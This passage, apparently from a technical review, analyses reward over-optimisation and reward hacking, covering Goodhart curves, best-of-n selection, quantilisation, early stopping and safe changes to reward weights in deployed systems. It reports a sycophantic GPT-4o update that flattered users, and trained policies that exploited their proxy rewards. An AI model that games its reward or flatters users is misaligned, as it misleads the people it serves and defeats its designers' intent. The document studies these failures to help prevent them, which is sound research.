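Their method trains a policy on the current reward and collects judgements of whether its runs are better than those of a reference policy. It then adjusts g to match those judgements and repeats. If the old reward already ranks a pair of runs correctly, the method keeps g close to zero on both. If the old reward ranks them wrongly, the method keeps g close to zero on the preferred run, which makes it more likely to lower the reward of the worse run than to raise that of the better one. This suits the on-ramp problem, where the old reward is mostly sensible but is too high for one kind of behaviour.

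The tests covered traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small gridworld where an agent waters tomatoes. The method matched or beat every alternative in all four, and after two rounds of corrections it was ahead in all but traffic control. The experiments used three random seeds, and a program answered the questions by consulting the true reward. Real people would make different mistakes and might not notice the faults. The method also trains a new policy in every round, so it cannot repair a frozen one.

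### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from the assumption that designers choose rewards that work in the situations they had in mind. The stated reward is then evidence about the goal and need not be correct everywhere. If w* is the true list of weights and w̃ the stated one, the model gives

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̄(w̃))

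Here φ̄(w̃) lists the component totals that the stated reward produces in the designer's test environment, and β sets how reliably the designer picks a good reward. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over the true weights.

Suppose the warehouse designer wrote D − E after testing the robot in an empty building. No near misses could occur there, so the designer's choice of reward gives no information about how bad they are. If the penalty per near miss could be 0, 3 or 6, and these were equally likely before we saw the designer's reward, they are still equally likely afterwards. A cautious planner can then compare the robot's possible behaviours under each penalty.

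| Behaviour | Penalty 0 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Steady | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Medium | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast | 5 | −13 | −31 | −31 |

The planner picks Steady, which has both the best worst case and the best average. It avoids near misses even though the designer never mentioned them.

The result depends on where the designer tested the reward. If people had been in the building and the designer had still written D − E, this would count in the model as evidence that near misses matter little, even if the designer had merely overlooked them. The calculation can include near misses only if they are on the list of components, with an unknown weight. A frozen policy trained only on energy weights could not carry out the planner's choice. The original method used planning algorithms instead of reinforcement learning to keep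 the computation manageable, and Wei and colleagues think this confines it to fairly simple tasks.

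## When a higher score means a worse outcome

Suppose the warehouse operator lets a search program set the energy weight and uses hourly deliveries as the fitness measure. At the nominal weight of 1, the robot chooses Medium and makes 14 deliveries. Below 0.6 it switches to Fast and makes 17, so the search picks a weight in that range. The intended goal, D − 3N, falls from 11 to −1 because near misses rise from one to six an hour. Fresh runs would confirm the 17 deliveries, because the increase is not due to luck.

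Over-optimisation occurs when the search pushes a measure so far that the intended goal gets worse while the measure still improves. It is an example of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control.

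Deliveries are a reasonable measure of the goal at first. If the search starts at an energy weight of 2, moving from Slow to Medium adds four deliveries and one near miss, and the goal rises from 10 to 11. Moving from Medium to Fast adds three deliveries and five near misses, and the goal falls. Extra deliveries raise the goal only if they add, on average, less than a third of a near miss each. The first move adds 0.25 near misses per extra delivery, and the second adds 1.67.

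### Curves for selection and for training

The most detailed measurements come from language models using best-of-n. The model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model's weights don't change, so the procedure only selects among its answers, much like a random search over conditions.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens to real quality as answers are optimised against a proxy reward model. This required far more judgements than people could supply, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised answers against the proxies,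 by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. These curves fitted the results:

Selection: R = d(α − βd)

Training: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised answers and the original ones. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical. The number α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain as d grows. Gao and colleagues chose the selection formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

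Under the selection formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Because divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, if the peak comes at 100 answers, the whole gain is lost at about 5 million.

Gao and colleagues conclude that divergence from the original model is a poor way to compare amounts of optimisation across methods. Training moved much further from the original model than selection did before its gold score peaked. But when they compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the gold scores were much more similar, and training reached the higher peak.

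They attribute the curve to two main causes. The first is selection for noise, which makes the gold score rise less than the proxy score but never makes it fall if the noise is well behaved. The second is that optimisation leads to unusual answers, where the proxy's rules of thumb no longer hold. For example, among ordinary answers, longer ones may be better, but a proxy that learned this will also give high scores to absurdly long ones. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. All of these results measure quality by the gold model, so they leave out any mismatch between that model and what people want.

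*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the training curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's judgements, and the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic.

### Why training can turn away from the goal

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. It represents a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. With finitely many states and actions, the possible lists form a solid with flat faces, and the expected return under any reward is a linear function of the list.

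Training on a proxy roughly follows the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, this is the proxy's own direction, so the true return also rises if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may lower the true return. Each further turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk grows as training continues.

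Karwowski and colleagues generated small grid worlds, trees and random environments, along with pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as the proxy was optimised further. Because the rewards were random, this figure can't be used to estimate how often the same thing happens with rewards that people design.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied more realistic tasks, including the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators that Pan and colleagues had used. They start from a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions of that policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For instance, average speed correlates with short journey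 times when cars drive normally, but not once the trained cars block an on-ramp.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The penalty in the fourth column discourages the policy from visiting states and taking actions that are rare under the reference policy.

| Task | Reference policy | Trained on proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
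| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, agents trained on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy, and those trained with the penalty did better than it. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that scored highest on the true reward in each task, and a designer usually can't measure the true reward so freely.

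A penalty on changes in individual actions worked less well. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose level drifts far out of the healthy range. The effects of a small change in a reward weight could accumulate in the same way, because the weight affects every step of a run.

### When rare errors dominate the top scores

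The harm from selecting for a high score depends on how the score's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes a score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. With such errors, a very high score usually comes from an extreme error, and V is about average.

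They prove this for a simple rule that accepts every candidate scoring above a threshold. If V and the error X are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average V of the accepted candidates approaches the average V of all candidates as the threshold rises. If X instead has a sufficiently light tail and V has no upper limit, the average V of the accepted candidates rises without limit.

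A rare fault in a simulator can have a similar effect. In an invented example, the true quality of weight settings follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One setting in 1,000, regardless of quality, triggers the fault, which adds 6 to its score. Every other setting's score equals its true quality.

| Minimum score | Average true quality of settings that reach it |
|---|---|
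| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 |

Nearly all the accepted settings are good when the minimum score is 2, but nearly all are faulty when it is 4. Quality would rise again at higher minimums because the fault adds only a fixed amount to the score, so even a setting with the fault would have to be good to reach the minimum. Quality would not recover in this way if the errors were heavy-tailed.

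Kwa and colleagues also show that, with heavy-tailed scores, a policy can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point in KL divergence, by producing an extreme score very rarely. A KL penalty is therefore not guaranteed to prevent this. They tested two open reward models for language and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed, though they doubt that error and value are independent in practice. Their tests provide little evidence about distance scores from a physics simulator. Capping the score at a physically plausible distance would at least limit how far a single fault can raise it.

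### Selection from a frozen policy

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies over-optimisation by selection. It ranks candidates by proxy score and treats true quality as a function of rank. Suppose a setting's true quality equals the share of other settings it outscores, except that the top 1% by score are reckless and have a true quality of zero. The highest-scoring of n random settings then has an average true quality of n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹.

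| Settings tested | Chance that the winner is reckless | Average worth of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,500 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

Testing ten settings gives much better results than testing one, but testing 1,500 gives much worse results. In one such experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made quality fall as scores rose among the top-scoring answers in a pool of 60,000. They then replaced strict selection with soft selection, which picks answers at random but favours higher scores. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than strict selection when choosing from about 50 or more answers.

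They also state a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. They state it for every bounded, non-negative true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. If the top 0.01% of settings in the example were worth 1, the average would rise to 0.81 at ten settings, fall to 0.06 at 500 and rise again to almost 1 at 100,000, changing direction twice. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if true quality rises and then falls as the score increases.

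*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the loss from best-of-n grows at least in proportion to the reward model's error times the square root of n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) judges answers by how often they win pairwise comparisons. Best-of-n is still open to reward hacking on this measure, but the paper gives a variant that provably removes the problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n grew, but kept rising with more pessimistic scoring. A search over reward weights could be pessimistic too, by subtracting a penalty for conditions far from those used in training.

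### Safety and task progress on a robot arm

The closest experiment to a search over reward weights is in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A frozen robot policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time. A simulator predicted the result of each, and the program chose the one with the highest score, which added safety and task progress with weights of 0.5 each. The researchers then added errors to the simulator, such as 10 centimetres of noise in object positions or an arm that responds too strongly, but not to the environment where the robot acted.

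Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, raising the number of candidates from one to 75 still helped a little. Safe completion rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, and the share of episodes with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, safe completion rose to 49.8% and the share with a violation fell to 4.5%. The errors removed about half of the gain in completion and most of the gain in safety.

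In the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, when the prediction overstated the arm's response, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% and violations rose from 10% to 18% as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect, and with 50 episodes at each setting, a drop of this size could be chance.

Their analysis of individual decisions is stronger evidence. They took the same saved decisions and applied a rule that considers only candidates predicted to be safe. The rule chose an unsafe action 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. More candidates gave the program more chances to find an action that scored well because the simulator wrongly predicted it was safe. Raising the safety weight cannot help with these actions, because their predicted safety score is already perfect.

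Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies. Soft selection raised safe completion by about four points under two kinds of error, but barely changed it under the third. New weights on safety and progress, fitted using the accurate simulator, worked well on the tasks near human hands, where safe completion reached 86% with 75 candidates. Across all the held-out tasks, the new weights helped slightly under one kind of error but made both measures worse under another.

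### The case for searching a few weights

Searching over reward weights is arguably safer than retraining, because the network's parameters are frozen and the search can only choose among behaviours the policy already has. If the warehouse robot never learned the shortcut through the canteen, no energy weight will make it go that way, but it might discover the route if it were retrained to maximise deliveries.

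Random search also has a limit that holds however bad the fitness measure is. Suppose a program draws n settings independently from some distribution and keeps one of them by any rule. Let p be the probability that a single draw is reckless. The winner can be reckless only if at least one of the n settings is, so

P(winner is reckless) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

The same argument works for any group of settings, so the winner is at most n times as likely as a single draw to come from that group. Any later event, such as a collision, is therefore at most n times as likely under the winner as it is on average across the sampled settings.

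The divergence has a limit too. Let u be the share of possible settings that a given setting outscores. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n has a rank below u only if all n settings do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence between the two distributions is

KL = ∫ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1)E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

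The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n under this density. The formula is exact if no two settings tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) works with the same density and derives upper bounds on the divergence for discrete outputs, such as text, where it can be smaller than the formula gives.

For 1,500 settings, the divergence is at most 6.3. Retraining has no such limit. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no penalty on it.

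AMOR offers a little practical support. Alegre and colleagues first tried to train the character's policy directly on the discriminator's score, but the policy fell back on a narrow set of behaviours, a failure called mode collapse. A controller that optimised the same kind of score by setting AMOR's reward weights did not collapse. It also reduced the error in the joint angles, which the discriminator's score does not measure directly, so the higher score did not make tracking less accurate.

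But the remark about collapse is a single sentence without figures, and mode collapse may come from unstable training rather than over-optimisation. The discriminator also learns alongside the policy, so its scoring changes during training, unlike a fixed fitness measure. The controller chooses weights 50 times a second, or 1,500 times in a 30-second episode, so it has much more freedom than a search that picks one setting and keeps it.

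### Where the protection runs out

The n-fold limit is weak for large n. With 1,500 settings, it is informative only if the behaviour occurs in fewer than one sampled setting in 1,500. If one setting in 1,000 is reckless and reckless settings score highest, the selected setting will be reckless 78% of the time. If only one in a million is reckless, the limit puts that chance at no more than 0.15%.

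A correlation between the fitness measure and the goal doesn't help much at this scale either. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on true improvement, which also covers a one-off choice between settings. With both gains in standard deviations across the sampled settings, and a correlation of r between score and goal, it is

gain in goal ≥ (1/r) × [gain in score − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here χ² is another measure of how far selection departs from random choice, and for the best of n settings it equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If r is 0.9 and the scores are normally distributed, the bound guarantees an average gain in the goal of about 0.7 standard deviations for the best of ten settings, and no gain from about 60 settings onwards. The bound covers the worst case; if score and goal were jointly normal, the best of 1,500 settings would gain about three standard deviations.

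Evolutionary search does not meet the assumption of independent draws, because each generation starts from the highest-scoring candidates of the last. Suppose that a game-playing agent with 18 style weights becomes reckless only when all 18 are in the upper half of their ranges. A random draw has a 1 in 262,144 chance of landing there, so the chance that any of 1,500 draws does is about 0.6%. If each increase raises the score a little, an evolutionary search can reach the same region step by step. The genetic algorithm of Wei and colleagues drew only its first 50 conditions before selection began.

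The n-fold limit is also relative to the sampled settings, which may be a poor reference. Wei and colleagues let the search use conditions up to ten times larger than any in training. A strange gait may be common across such conditions even if it never occurred within the trained range, and the limit then does not protect against it.

Training under many weights can also make reckless behaviour easy to select. An ordinary warehouse robot trained at the nominal weight learns only Medium. A reward-conditioned one trained on energy weights from 0 to 2 also learns Fast, which it chooses for 30% of that range. If a program tests ten random weights from the range and keeps the one with the most deliveries, it ends up with Fast 97% of the time. Gigaflow's training likewise produced drivers that run red lights, in this case deliberately, to create varied traffic. Narrowing the warehouse search to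 weights between 0.8 and 1.2 helps, because the robot always chooses Medium in that range, whatever the fitness measure.

Selecting repeatedly weakens the limit much faster than adding candidates does. Khattar and colleagues' robot could choose among 75 candidates up to 40 times in an episode, so the limit for the episode is 75⁴⁰. A weight search that chooses one setting for the whole deployment selects only once.

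Even a modest limit leaves room for powerful optimisation. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made up to 5,000 versions of a language model by adding random noise to its parameters, tested each on a small set of problems and let the best 50 vote on answers. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods at equal computation, though part of the gain came from better formatting. By the reasoning above, a random member of the best 50 out of 5,000 is at most 100 times as likely to have any given property as a random version is. The changes that most improved one task also tended to make others worse, so selecting on a single measure risks harming performance on others. The method changes parameters, so the result doesn't show that changing reward weights offers as much scope for optimisation.

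Searching a few weights therefore protects better than retraining does against behaviours that the policy never learned or that are very rare across the settings tested. It gives little protection against behaviours that varied training has made common.

### Picking at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a milder kind of selection called quantilisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. A quantiliser ranks the options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, rather than always taking the highest. The motivating example is a system that must make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

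Choosing at random from the top fraction q of options limits the expected harm. Let C be the average harm of an option drawn from the original distribution, where harm is never negative. Even if the top fraction accounted for all of the harm, the average within it would be C/q, so the expected harm can't exceed that. With q = 10%, it is at most ten times the original average, however many options the program examines. In a search over 1,500 settings, the program would choose at random among the best 150.

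In the earlier example where the top 1% of settings are reckless, a quantiliser with q = 10% picks a reckless one 10% of the time. Its picks are worth 0.85 on average, while the best of 1,500 is worth almost zero. When the measure is good, however, the quantiliser does worse than taking the best. If scores are normally distributed, its picks average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.4 for the best of 1,500.

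How useful the bound is depends on the original distribution. Across energy weights from 0 to 2, the warehouse robot averages 2.2 near misses an hour and a score of 7.1 on the intended goal. A quantiliser that ranks the weights by deliveries and uses q = 50% picks Fast 60% of the time. The robot then averages 4 near misses an hour, within the bound of 4.3, but its score on the intended goal falls to 3.8. With q = 30%, the quantiliser always picks Fast. Choosing a weight at random would have served the operator better than using either value of q.

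A designer also has to choose q without knowing how large the errors are. The guarantee holds only on average over possible draws. An operator who draws one setting and uses it for a year may get an unsafe one, so that setting still needs testing. If the program draws a new setting for each decision, the bound multiplies with every draw, as it does for best-of-n.

### Stopping before the goal falls

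Early stopping ends the optimisation at the point where the goal might start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for training that needs only an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Suppose that the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. Its angle with the true reward is then at most φ + θ, so the true return cannot fall as long as φ + θ is no more than 90 degrees. This is the same as

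cos φ ≥ sin θ

The left side is the rate at which the step raises the proxy's return, as a fraction of the fastest possible rate. Training should stop when this fraction drops below sin θ. For example, if the true reward might be 30 degrees away from the proxy, training stops once the rate falls below half its maximum.

The rule prevented every fall in true return in their experiments. However, it stops as soon as any possible true reward might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. It lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if θ is too small. The rule also assumes gradual progress, but a warehouse robot that jumps from Medium to Fast at a weight of 0.6 shows no sign of slowing down first.

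Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping in their training experiments. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

When selecting the best of n candidates, the simplest form of early stopping is to limit n. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, estimates the best n from a sample of candidates with both proxy and true scores. The sample has to include enough top-ranked candidates, because their two scores are the most likely to diverge. A designer who has tested only ordinary settings has no data on the region the search will reach.

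An operator can also check the goal directly during the search. If the goal is easy to measure, the search should use it as the fitness measure. If each check takes days of observation, the operator can check only the settings that beat the best score so far. A random search over 1,500 settings finds only about eight of these on average, counting the first setting (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,500 = 7.9). In the warehouse, the operator could count near misses at each new record, see the goal fall from 11 to −1 at the move to Fast, and go back to Medium. This requires the operator to know that near misses matter.

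## Changing the weights of a system already in use

Suppose the warehouse robot has worked at an energy weight of 1 for a year, and the operator now wants more deliveries. The operator can enter a lower weight in seconds, but a bad setting that would only waste computing time in a simulator immediately puts people in the building at risk. The staff are also used to the robot's current behaviour and may act differently once it changes.

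### What the release tests covered

Before release, the operator tested the robot only at a weight of 1. The results also hold at 0.65, where it still drives as Medium, but the operator could not tell from them that the robot switches to Fast below 0.6.

Each new setting therefore needs its own tests, including tests long enough to detect rare accidents. With many inputs, testing every setting on a physical system is infeasible. The driving policy in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* is conditioned on ten numbers, and testing every combination of just their lowest and highest values would take 1,024 rounds.

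A test result also applies to only one version of the network. *CounterPlay* (September 2026) improves a driving policy for one fixed deployment condition, a "normal" driving style. The policy receives the normal condition as input and learns to imitate successful retries in other styles. Ordinary training under random weights continues at the same time. For comparison, the researchers trained two more policies under the normal input, one to copy the aggressive style and one to copy the cautious style, without looking for failures first. They tested every policy under three conditions. Each cell gives the benchmark score, then the share of tasks with an at-fault collision.

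| Policy | Normal | Halfway | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 58.5 / 3.75% | 64.2 / 4.03% | 69.9 / 4.38% |
| Ordinary training continued | 58.7 / 2.17% | 64.7 / 2.75% | 69.5 / 3.12% |
| Copying the aggressive style | 65.4 / 4.46% | 70.1 / 4.62% | 66.2 / 5.08% |
| Copying the cautious style | 61.2 / 1.86% | 65.8 / 1.90% | 68.9 / 2.20% |
| *CounterPlay* | 66.6 / 2.57% | 73.6 / 1.79% | 73.6 / 1.92% |

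The improvement carried over to the two styles that the method did not target, but the normal style went from having the fewest at-fault collisions of the three to having the most. These differences are uncertain because there were only three training seeds. An operator who had picked the normal style for its safety would need to compare the styles again after the update.

Carry-over can also do harm. Copying the aggressive style using only the normal input raised the normal score by seven points, but it lowered the aggressive score by almost four and increased collisions under all three conditions. None of these tests covered a cautious condition or any other point in the trained range.

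A policy can also improve on average and still fail where the original succeeded. Across 8,000 runs on difficult scenes, *CounterPlay* completed about 850 in which the original policy had run out of time. It also failed in roughly 270 runs that the original had completed, about one in 20 of them, so a passenger who regularly takes one of those routes would be worse off.

### Driving among unfamiliar traffic

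*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, from May 2026, tests an unchanged driving policy as the other drivers change. The policy had learned by self-play, with a simple fixed reward for reaching its goal without crashing or leaving the road. The researchers placed it among eight kinds of traffic, in 1,000 scenes chosen for heavy interaction and 1,000 chosen at random.

| Other traffic | At-fault collisions, interactive scenes | At-fault collisions, random scenes |
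|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself, as in training | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Conditioned policy, aggressive | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Conditioned policy, normal | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Conditioned policy, cautious | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| Mixture of those three styles | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Rule-based drivers | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Network that imitates human driving | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Replayed recordings of real traffic | 21.2% | 9.5% |

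The last row overstates the danger, because recorded cars cannot react to the tested driver. Even excluding that row, collisions in the interactive scenes were up to 12 times as common as among copies. Over 100 billion training steps, the collision rate among copies stayed near zero, while the rate among rule-based drivers remained about ten times as high and did not steadily improve.

This driver does not take reward weights as an input, so the experiment does not directly test changing its condition. But the aggressive, normal and cautious traffic all come from one frozen network and differ only in their condition. Changing that condition from aggressive to cautious raised the tested driver's collisions from 9 to 59 in 1,000 scenes, although the tested driver itself was unchanged. Four other planners, some rule-based, also had the most collisions among cautious traffic in the interactive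 scenes. An operator who makes a fleet more cautious can therefore make driving harder for other cars, though the weights may account for only part of the effect, because the cautious setting also lowers the target speed and moves cars off the lane centre.

A cautious setting does not guarantee fewer collisions for the car that uses it. When the researchers let the conditioned policy drive among rule-based cars, the aggressive style crashed most often, but the cautious style crashed slightly more often than the normal one. They attribute this to hesitation in dense traffic. Both styles have the same collision weight, so someone who compared only that weight would expect no difference in safety.

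### Facebook's ranking weights

The drivers in these tests were programs that did not adapt to new settings, but people and companies can study a new setting and change their behaviour. The best-documented example is Facebook's change in early 2018 to how it ranked posts in its News Feed, the stream of posts each user sees. This differs from changing the weights on which a frozen policy is conditioned, because Facebook's weights were part of a ranking formula and no agent had learned beforehand how to act under them. The similarity is that a company changed the weights of a live system while the people affected could respond.

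Metz reported for CNN Business that Facebook users were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017, and that the company responded with a measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe the point system. A like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text for 5, and a significant comment or message for 30. Facebook multiplied these values by a factor that depended on how close the people involved were.

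Under those weights, a post with 200 likes and two significant comments earns 260 points, and one with 50 likes and 20 such comments earns 650. The weights therefore favour posts that start arguments. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage to get comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from half to 80%, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Testing the new weights on old posts could not have revealed this shift, because those posts were written before anyone had adapted to the weights.

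The evidence for the size of the effect is weaker, because much of it comes from parties and publishers describing their own behaviour, and some of them had lost traffic through the change. BuzzFeed, whose chief executive complained to Facebook, had 13% less traffic in the first half of 2018 than in the previous six months. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

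Some coverage, including The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, stressed the weight on the "angry" reaction. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that all the new emoji had the same weight. The Cato Institute added that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had much more overall influence on the ranking. This does not rule out a problem with the weights on comments and reshares. Facebook's data scientists blamed the heavy weighting of reshared material for making angry voices louder.

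By the company's own figures, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. But when data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse. Staff later proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. According to an internal memo from April 2020, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", so the correction would be judged by the measure it was meant to correct.

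### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

Operators usually judge a change to a live system by figures they already collect, such as deliveries, clicks or ratings. Those figures then become the fitness measure, even if nobody chose them for that purpose. If the warehouse operator tries a new energy weight each week and keeps the one with the most deliveries, the operator is running a slow search with the staff as test subjects, and the search will settle on Fast. Demand also varies from week to week, so the chosen weight may have produced the most deliveries only because it was tried in a busy week.

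OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

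OpenAI retrained the model, which produced new parameters, so the case shows what changing the balance of rewards can do but not how a frozen policy responds to a new condition. The failure of the tests is relevant to both approaches. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The training had just begun to reward the same kind of approval, so the model could be expected to do well in them even if it had only learned to flatter. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched it.

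The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the behaviour was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem with no easy fix, so restoring the earlier model removed the new fault but probably not the underlying tendency.

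### Control of the input

Anyone who can set a reward-conditioned policy's condition can make it act in any style it learned. Gigaflow's styles included drivers likely to run red lights. The conditioned policy in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* was trained with collision weights from 0 to 3, and it uses 3 for its normal style and 0.2 for its aggressive one. A person with access to that weight can make the car drive carelessly without altering the network, so a check that the network's files are unchanged would not detect the change.

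The operator can put a separate program in front of the policy to reject any setting that isn't on a permitted list. A stronger measure is to replace the policy with a second network trained to copy it only at the permitted settings. The second network has much less opportunity to learn the careless styles, but the operator must retrain it to add a setting.

Even if the input is locked, updating the network can change how the agent behaves. In the *CounterPlay* comparison, training made the car drive in the aggressive style when its condition was set to "normal", and it then had more at-fault collisions under that setting. An approval therefore has to name both the condition and the version of the network.

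### Why change the weights after release at all

Changing the reward weights is faster than retraining. AMOR's engineers tuned their robot in about a day, whereas a single training run takes five days. During those five days, a robot with a known fault either keeps working with it or stands idle.

Some faults also appear only in use. A simulator may get friction wrong, and a trial with a few users may miss problems that appear once everyone has the new version. Changing the weights can then fix the fault. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced its boost for long chains of reshares on civic and health topics, after early tests showed that this helped limit the spread of false content. OpenAI's change to the system prompt is even closer to changing a condition, since it altered only the model's input, and it took effect before the company restored the old model.

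The strongest argument is that a frozen network still behaves as it did before at its old settings. Retraining can change its behaviour at every setting at once, as with the roughly 270 runs that *CounterPlay* broke. If the warehouse operator tries a weight of 0.8 and dislikes the result, going back to 1 restores exactly the policy that passed the release tests.

Restoring the old weights doesn't undo the effects of the new ones. Political parties that had learned to write angry posts would not forget how if Facebook returned to its old weights. Staff who stopped trusting the robot after a week of near misses may keep avoiding its aisles, and changing the weights back does not undo an injury. Being able to reverse the change is a good reason to adjust the weights rather than retrain, but the new weights still need to be tested first.

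### Change control

Change control means deciding in advance who may change a system, within what limits and after which tests. For a reward-conditioned policy, the limits are an approved region of conditions. The warehouse operator could approve energy weights from 0.7 to 1.2 after closely spaced tests showed that the robot drives as Medium throughout that range and that the jumps at 0.6 and 1.33 lie safely outside it. With several weights, a list of tested combinations is safer than a range for each, because values that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Any automatic search, including cautious methods such as quantilisation, should draw only from the approved region.

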